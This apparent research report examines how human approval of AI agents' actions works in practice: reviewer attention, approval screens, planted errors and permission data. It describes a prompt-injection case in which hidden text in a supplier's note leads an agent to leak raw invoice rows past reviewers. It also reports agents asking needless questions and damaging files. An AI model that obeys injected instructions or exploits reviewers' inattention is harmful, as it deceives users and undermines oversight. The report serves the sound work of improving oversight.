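A better agent also leaves fewer mistakes to fix, so the extra human time needed to find each one matters mainly when the remaining mistakes are serious. A team can reasonably stop reviewing if reviews only catch clumsy wording, but stopping is harder to justify if one proposal in a thousand would send money to the wrong account.

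The formula assumes that the reviewer works equally well throughout. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. In that model, safety was highest when the system sent only some of the risky actions for review. Nobody has yet confirmed this with real reviewers, but it suggests that adding reviews can make the existing ones less useful.

### Asking only when unsure

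The obvious way to save time is to skip reviews that are unlikely to change anything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an agent should ask. Let p be the probability that its action is right, w the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a review. Acting alone costs (1 − p)w on average, so asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − c/w

If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If it costs fifty times as much, the threshold rises to 98%. These thresholds are based only on the mistakes that a review prevents, so the agent should ask somewhat more often if the team also wants training data.

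The agent also needs a good estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. They also differed widely in how readily they asked. Some tended to act alone even when they were right little more than half the time, while others usually asked even at 90% accuracy.

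After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, a small model made the correct decision almost 100% of the time, even on a kind of task left out of the training. But the prompt gave the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. The model had not learned to estimate this itself, so when the prompt left out the figure, the model made one up, and about 84% of its decisions were correct.

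Agents can also waste time by asking too many questions. On 82–93% of unambiguous requests, the models tested in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked needless questions, such as which draft the user meant when the context made it clear.

Confident mistakes are a more serious problem for training. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the agent is unsure about 100 proposals, including 21 of the wrong ones. Reviewing only those 100 takes 4.8 reviews per rejection, compared with 33 when reviewing all 1,000. But the other nine mistakes go unreviewed, so the agent learns only from mistakes in proposals it was already unsure about.

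In robotics, a common way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a policy and check whether they disagree. ThriftyDAgger combines this test with an estimate of the chance of completing the task, and *Physical AI* notes that the method depends on both estimates being accurate. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how the disagreement test can fail in a driving simulator. It didn't trigger a request for help when the car ahead turned suddenly, although the expert would have taken over, and it later triggered one on a curve that the agent could already handle.

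Their own method, AIM, learns from earlier takeovers to predict when the expert would object to the agent's action. After about 2,000 steps that required the expert's attention, agents trained with AIM succeeded on 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. HG-DAgger, which requires the expert to watch all the time, reached 61%. However, the expert was a trained program, which can take over instantly, while a person called to a moving car first has to work out what is going on.

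*UniIntervene++* reports a much larger saving on five tasks with a real robot arm. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and the average success rate was 90%, compared with HIL-SERL's 84%. Two automatic methods made most of the corrections. One steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other used programmed movements suited to the task.

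Corrections were still common, with the helpers and people together controlling 56% of the steps. Some of the human work had moved to preparing the helpers. The robot failed completely on both tasks that the researchers tried without the programmed movements. The 0.77% also leaves out the time a person spent standing by.

Measurements of human time saved are harder to find for language-model agents. Guo and colleagues trained models on recorded takeovers to predict when a user would step in. In a live test, users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful, but these ratings don't measure time saved. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) points out that even an accurate prediction of failure doesn't guarantee that stepping in will help.

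Fixed limits have produced a clearer time saving. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission requests fell 84% in internal use after the company set boundaries within which Claude Code could work without asking. These limits save time by removing reviews, which also removes verdicts a team could have trained on.

An agent can also ask for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) develops a theory of agents that avoid catastrophe nearly as well as their mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone only when a situation is close to one it has already asked about. This requires a measure of closeness that reflects danger, because two refund forms may look almost identical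 even though one has the wrong account number.

### Seeking errors, reusing checkers and sampling

Another way to save time is to create situations where errors are more likely. In Space Invaders, the agent stopped going near the barriers after the person blocked it from shooting the leftmost one. It rarely reached the other two, so Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

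A bank could run its agent on difficult old cases in a test copy of its software. If this raised the rejection rate from 3% to 30%, the bank would get one rejection about every 3.3 reviews instead of every 33. But these reviews wouldn't be part of serving customers, so the bank would have to pay for all of them as an extra expense. It would also find mainly the kinds of errors somebody had thought to look for, and the results would make errors seem more common than they are.

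Reusing a checker reduces the labelling needed per agent. Saunders and colleagues applied their Pong checker to agents with different designs, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone, and it blocked every catastrophe without new labels. However, the Pong checker only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Road Runner, the early checker failed on the later behaviour of the same agent that had supplied its training data, so a new agent in a complex task will probably need some new reviews.

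Reviewing a random sample can reveal errors that nobody expected, including those the agent is confident about, but it finds them slowly. In the example with 1,000 proposals, reviewing 90 of the 900 confident ones would find about one of the nine mistakes. Sampling is more useful for estimating how common errors are. If a random sample of n actions contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one action in 1,000 is wrong therefore takes about 3,000 reviews without an error, or about 17 hours at 20 seconds each. A sample of that size would still have a 97% chance of missing a mistake that happens once in 100,000 actions, however serious it is.

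## How should an approval step be designed so that its records are worth learning from?

A review takes someone's attention whether or not it leaves a useful record. The record's usefulness depends largely on how the team designs the approval step, starting with how much of the agent's work each verdict covers.

### What to review

Most commercial agents that stop for approval ask about one command at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs. A few work differently, such as the coding agent Devin, which asks people to approve a plan and later the finished code change.

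A verdict on a single action is the easiest to train on, because it is clear which action the reviewer judged. But some mistakes don't show in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. A reviewer who sees only that request will probably approve it, and the leak will then be recorded as good work.

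Reviewing a plan can catch a wrong approach before the agent acts, but a plain rejection doesn't identify the faulty step. A team can learn more from each rejection by asking the reviewer to mark the first wrong step. If that is step six of ten, the first five steps count as approved, the sixth as rejected, and the last four get no label. Approval of a plan is still weak evidence of how well the agent will carry it out.

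Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching to support judgement. The agent completes a logical unit of work, and the reviewer judges the related actions together. But the reviewer needs to be able to remove single items. If one payment in a batch of fifty is wrong and the reviewer can only approve or reject the whole batch, the log will contain either one false approval or 49 false rejections.

Reviewing finished outcomes is practical when tasks are small. The 17 developers in Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated small tasks, which made checking afterwards easier and watching the agent optional. With longer tasks, the reviewer has to search for the mistake. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people do this. The participants typically read through the agent's history from the beginning, and seven disliked checking only at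 the end.

Reviewing outcomes also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades actions partly by reversibility. Drafting an email is fully reversible, blocking a card is partially reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. A bank could therefore review drafts in batches but should hold each risky payment for approval before it goes through.

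### What to show

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen for 12 decisions, and in six of them the proposed action would have broken the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
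| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the names of the file and recipient, and a note that the agent made the file from raw invoice rows. It doesn't include a judgment on whether sending the file would break the restriction, so the reviewer has to decide that independently.

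Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the last screen than with the full log, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

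Better screens improve approvals more than rejections as training data. If 3% of an agent's proposals were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, 1.8% of approvals would be mistaken with the short description and 0.9% with the consequence screen. But only about 14% of rejections would concern unsafe actions with either screen, because reviewers who see more information reject more safe actions as well as more unsafe ones. Real reviewers see unsafe actions less often than the participants did, so they may reject less readily.

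The consequence has to come from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent used to make which others. It detected 107 of 120 violations. Without the links between files, it detected 60% of multi-step violations, down from 86%. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would notice a wrong one.

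An explanation from the agent is a weaker aid. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research showing that explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For a payment, a link to the bank details on the invoice is probably more useful than a paragraph on why the payment is correct. The log should also store exactly what the screen showed, because that is what the reviewer judged.

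### Which answers to offer

Wang and colleagues found that production systems most often let the reviewer answer yes or no, with an option such as "always allow" to remember the answer. This saves time but is a poor source of training data, because the reviewer gives one label and the system stops asking about that kind of action, even if a later version of the agent handles it differently.

A plain yes or no also forces reviewers to combine several judgements. At T-Tech, an estimated 37.2% of rejections concerned acceptable suggestions. A graded verdict could keep these apart:

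| Reviewer's answer | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Right as it stands | Approval |
| Acceptable, but I would do it differently | Approval of the proposal, with the edit as the preferred version |
| Wrong | Rejection, with the replacement as an example |
| Can't tell from this screen | No label for the agent, but a report to the engineers |

Reviewers who answer "wrong" could choose a reason code from a short list, such as a wrong fact, a broken rule or an action taken too early. If choosing a code takes five seconds and reviewers do it for 7% of 1,000 proposals, it adds about six minutes in total. Requiring a code for every proposal would add about 83 minutes.

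Asking for reasons only after a rejection makes approval quicker, which may tempt tired reviewers to approve. The team could let reviewers add most reason codes later, but Airbnb's pilot suggests that they should note missing information immediately. Reviewers may also learn to pick the first code on the list. Borovkov and colleagues recommend graded verdicts and reason codes but don't report testing either, so the benefit for training remains a reasonable guess.

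Some corrections are general instructions, such as "Always ask before X", an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. A team should store these as rules, because a rejection label on one action would not record that the instruction applies every time.

### Making reviewers think first

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to go along with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to interrupt this, known as cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

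The results below, from 199 people, are for choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three ways of making people think first didn't differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with any of them than with no AI. Participants also rated these versions as more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A team that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that produces worse labels.

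Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the agent's proposal also helps with training, because the log then contains an action they chose independently. But the reviewer has to do the whole job, which is too much work for routine cases. Since several actions may be right, a reviewer whose answer differs from the proposal should still judge whether the proposal is acceptable.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The closest test to an agent's approval step is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing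 step. Before giving feedback, one group identified an assumption behind a step, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and the "what if" group the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the one that just clicked "Proceed". People nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful.

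A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks contradicts this ranking and puts the assumptions group last for accuracy. It also reverses the raw finding that people judged error-free plans more accurately, so the model may code right and wrong answers in reverse. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence that either question helps.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of practice, discusses adding a forcing step when a programmer accepts a change. It bases this on the 2021 meal experiment and notes that the rule for when to use such a step has not been tested on code changes made by autonomous agents.

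People welcome some extra checks. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 39 of 48 participants preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end. Those checks made the tasks quicker, so participants could easily notice the benefit. But the benefit of thinking first appears only when the machine is wrong, and the reviewer may never learn of the error.

### Who decides

A reviewer's knowledge of the task appears to matter more than their experience with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable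 difference. A payments team should therefore choose reviewers who know payments and store each reviewer's level of expertise with the verdict.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's work. A manager whose supplier is waiting for money has a reason to approve the payment, and an agent trained on that manager's decisions may learn to favour suppliers who need payment urgently. Targets for the number of cases processed give every reviewer a similar incentive.

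A second reviewer can catch errors that the first missed and show which labels are uncertain, but only if the second person doesn't see the first verdict. The rate of agreement is misleading when people approve almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both approve 93% of proposals, they would agree by chance on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of them. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.23. When Dissanayake and colleagues had a second researcher independently label 24% of their data, the two researchers agreed only 75% of the time, but a weighted version of kappa was 0.632. Chance agreement is less likely when there are more labels to choose from.

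Two reviewers also catch fewer errors than one might expect, because both tend to miss the hard cases. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with a 95% chance that a reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. One reviewer misses 25% of errors. If the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, about 6% of errors would get past both, but in this example about 10% do.

### Measuring the quality of the labels

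Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent counts as having human approval only if the log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when unsure.

Review time is the easiest of these measures to collect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time needed to fix the defect. The amount of typing didn't distinguish the two groups, but people who found the defect spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A reviewer who knows that review time is measured can also inflate it by leaving the window open.

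Comparing each reviewer with their own past behaviour is more informative than applying one limit to everybody. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't increase when proposals become more complex. Self-ratings are also more informative when compared with the same person's other ratings. In the programming study, people were highly confident in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect.

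When edit and rejection rates fall, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Planted errors help the team tell which, because it knows the correct verdict in advance. Requiring a minimum rate would only encourage reviewers to change a comma or reject something harmless.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong suggestions as checks into a code-completion tool used by 55 students, such as code that counts down when the student needs to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions by pressing Tab tended to fail more of these checks (a rank correlation of 0.73), partly because anyone who accepts everything also accepts the planted errors. Failing the checks correlated only weakly with time spent looking at suggestions (−0.26) and with success on the programming task (−0.17). Planted errors may therefore measure attention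 better than skill.

Planted errors can also give too favourable a picture of how well reviewers catch mistakes. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and the team can plant only errors that it has thought of. Finding one may also make people more alert for a while. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the evidence is weak.

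Blind re-review can find errors that nobody planned. A second reviewer judges a random sample of past cases without seeing the first verdict or what happened afterwards. The outcome is hidden because knowing that a payment turned out to be fraudulent would make the original approval look careless, even if the first reviewer had no way to tell. Re-review still can't detect errors that both reviewers miss, and the second may guess that the first verdict was an approval, since most are.

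All these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company could use the data to rate its staff, which would give reviewers a reason to improve their numbers even when that made their judgements worse. An ethics board allowed Hutchison and colleagues not to warn their students about the wrong suggestions, but an employer has an ongoing relationship with its reviewers. It would be fairer to tell reviewers that some errors are planted, without saying which ones, and to use misses to schedule breaks or retraining. Training the agent may require giving some reviewers' labels more weight, but the data can identify reviewers by code numbers that managers can't link to names.

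### Dividing ten hours of review

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and the bank has ten hours of reviewer time. Reviewers could check every payment in just over nine hours if each decision took 33 seconds, as in the consequence-screen experiment. But checking a payment may mean opening the invoice and comparing bank details. If that takes two minutes, they could review only 300.

The bank classes 150 payments a day as high-risk because they are large or go to a new or changed account. Assume that 6% of these and 1% of the other 850 are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors. The day could then look like this:

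| Type of review | Reviews a day | Time | Errors caught in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-risk payments | 150 | 5 h | 144 of 180 |
| Random tenth of the others | 85 | 2 h 50 min | about 14 of 17 |
| Planted errors | 25 | 50 min | 400 of 500 |
| Blind second reviews | 40 | 1 h 20 min | Not counted |

The high-risk reviews prevent the most damage and supply most of the real corrections, but the agent learns from them only about dangers the bank already recognises. The random sample can reveal others. If several of its 14 errors involve duplicate invoices, for example, the bank can add possible duplicates to the high-risk group.

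The sample also gives an estimate of how many wrong payments get through. Fourteen confirmed errors in 1,700 reviews is 0.8%, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, the 765 payments a day that nobody reviews would include about eight wrong ones. Because the sample contains so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.7%.

The catch rate in that calculation comes from the planted errors. After 20 days, the bank would know it to within about 3.5 percentage points, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers would see 25 planted errors a day but only about ten real ones, which may make them more alert. The bank could therefore plant fewer once it has a reliable estimate. The system must block any planted payment that a reviewer approves. It should also keep planted errors out of the agent's training data,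 or the agent will be penalised for proposals it never made.

The second reviews show how much the bank can trust its labels. Twenty days would produce pairs of verdicts on 800 payments. If first reviewers rejected 80 of these payments and second reviewers approved 30 of those, more than a third of the rejections would be open to dispute and should carry less weight in training.

The bank must also correct for how it chose the cases. Each randomly sampled payment represents ten payments, so it should count ten times as much as a high-risk one when the aim is to represent the agent's ordinary work. Without this weighting, the error rate calculated from the real payments that people review would be 4.2%, compared with 1.75% for all payments. The weighting also makes a mistaken verdict on a sampled payment count ten times, so those verdicts are good candidates for the second reviews.

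## Do reviewers stay attentive as approvals multiply?

A bank can test its reviewers with planted errors and pay for second reviews, but many of the people who approve agents' actions are programmers working alone, and nobody checks their decisions. The largest datasets on their behavior come from the companies that make the agents.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it changes most files, runs most commands or goes online, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures in the same way, so the rise may not be a real change. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval,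 compared with 3% of its single requests.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, nearly half of active users wrote a very broad rule, which is almost everyone who wrote a rule at all. If they are shares of only the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users wrote a very broad one. At some point, 62% had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

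OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users of the company's coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of permission systems that found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A programmer who lets an agent run Python for some tests has also allowed any Python script it writes later. Standing permissions also make the approval rate harder to interpret, because the rate covers only the prompts that people still see.

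### What a high approval rate can't show

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. An automatic reviewer allowed 713 of those and stopped 7. A person who read every request and reached the same verdicts would have approved 99% of them.

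An invented example shows how little the rate reveals. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Safe requests stopped | Approval rate | Harmful share of approved requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 90 of 100 | 210 of 9,900 | 97% | 0.1% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% | 1.0% |

Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, but the second reviewer's approvals carry no information. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

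Anthropic interprets the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine them more closely than single requests. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, as proposed messages did at T-Tech. Someone who has already corrected the plan may consider the individual steps settled. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People could therefore be rejecting few single requests partly because they choose to focus on the plan.

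Surveys suggest that people also approve actions out of carelessness. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

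Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how carefully they reviewed. These figures are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the command is familiar. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

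Even attentive reviewers can approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files (at least six reports involved both problems). For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in that file. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approvals fail.

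### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has run the only large test that separates attentive approvals from routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

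Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a checker decides instead of the user. Anthropic reports the two totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers below are calculated from those by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

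The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and the checker caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed.

The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue doesn't fully explain the low catch rate, because people missed about five out of six commands even early on. The testers either arrived with a habit of approving prompts or never saw the prompts as something to examine.

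In the invented example, a reviewer with the testers' catch rate and a 97% approval rate would stop 14 of the 100 harmful requests. Harmful requests would make up 1% of requests before review and 0.9% of those approved, so the team would learn almost nothing from an approval.

The test environment may have made people look less attentive than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a person who approves deleting a folder in a throwaway environment may have read the command and decided that it didn't matter. They were also paid to work through a study, which gave them a reason to keep going. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous. A subtler mistake, such as one wrong digit in an account number, would probably get through more often.

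Each tester saw only one planted command, which kept them from becoming suspicious but leaves two possible explanations for the 13.6%. About one person in seven may read every prompt, or everyone may read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a team training on approvals could find the careful reviewers and give their verdicts more weight.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also a comparison of different people. The comparison is fair if the vendor timed the swap at random. But if the swap came after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly be the fastest, and they might have missed the command however early it appeared. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor timed the swap or how many testers were in each group.

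The most important missing figure is how often testers rejected safe commands. If they did so 3% of the time, like ordinary users, they rejected dangerous commands four or five times as often as safe ones overall, but less than twice as often after 50 prompts. Their decisions by then would have barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published a week before it began making auto mode the default. It doesn't list the commands it used. If they resembled the ones it had built the checker to stop, the 89% overstates the checker's performance. The human figure is less open to this objection, although Anthropic still decided what counted as clearly dangerous. The experiment also compared the checker with typical users, not careful ones. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had called the checker "arguably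 a regression" for anyone who manually approves every action with care, and the experiment doesn't contradict that.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He also points out that the checker still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's other claim, that auto mode resists hidden instructions from attackers. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the tester study either.

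People can do much better than 13.6%. In the test of approval screens by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers stopped 45% to 76% of unsafe actions, but they had no other work to do and unsafe actions were common. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw a single dangerous prompt among dozens of routine ones. The two studies used different actions and people, so we can't tell from them how much each of these conditions matters, but an approval gate in daily use is much more like Anthropic's test.

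### Why attention fades

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before coding agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the role of people who supervise automated processes. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. Operators also stop checking a machine effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

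An approval prompt partly solves the problem, because the agent stops until it gets an answer and the reviewer can't overlook the request as an operator might overlook a dial. But as with the log entry, a person can click without taking in the request.

Bainbridge also observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act suddenly hasn't had that time and decides with very little information. The same goes for a programmer who returns from other work to find an agent waiting for permission to change a database.

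People tend to check a reliable machine less closely, which researchers call "automation complacency". Wu and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor automation less when they are busy with other tasks, as people who use an agent to save time usually are. A better agent makes complacency more likely, because its reviewers see fewer mistakes. Planting errors to keep reviewers alert is risky. Bainbridge thought operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate, which is a reason to plant errors sparingly.

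Far more data is available from medicine. Software in clinics warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Earlier studies found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of these alerts. A doctor who carelessly dismisses an alert rejects the computer's advice, whereas a reviewer who carelessly approves an agent's action accepts the computer's proposal. For drug warnings, the effect is similar, because the prescription goes ahead without a second look.

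Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. People may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may get used to an alert by seeing it repeatedly. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

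The records support the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. A clinician who received two more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share (0.7² = 0.49). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference.

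Ancker and colleagues found little sign of the second explanation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, and the drop probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six is a small number, though, and in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

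Clinicians with more reminders may also differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients. Ancker and colleagues couldn't tell which dismissals were mistakes, and many were probably correct. When a reminder was repeated, clinicians who had dismissed the first one dismissed 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% for those who had accepted the first. A clinician who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder will often have the same reason when it appears again.

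If agents' reviewers behave like these clinicians, the number of pointless prompts they see matters more than how many months they have spent reviewing. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to alerts about as often as responding is worthwhile. If so, a programmer who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row learns to expect another, and the fall in the tester study could reflect learning as much as tiredness. A rest break would help with tiredness but wouldn't change a correct belief that nearly every prompt is routine. Removing useless alerts seems to help somewhat. In one hospital system, the share of alerts that pharmacists dismissed fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant ones.

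People who get too many alerts may also switch them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitors, covers 48 studies of alerting. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms and sometimes disable them, much as Claude Code users turn off permission prompts.

### From approving to interrupting

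A programmer who turns off the approval prompts can still supervise the agent by watching what it does and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs of a shift toward this kind of supervision in records of Claude Code use. In the paper, a turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

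| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that approve every action automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

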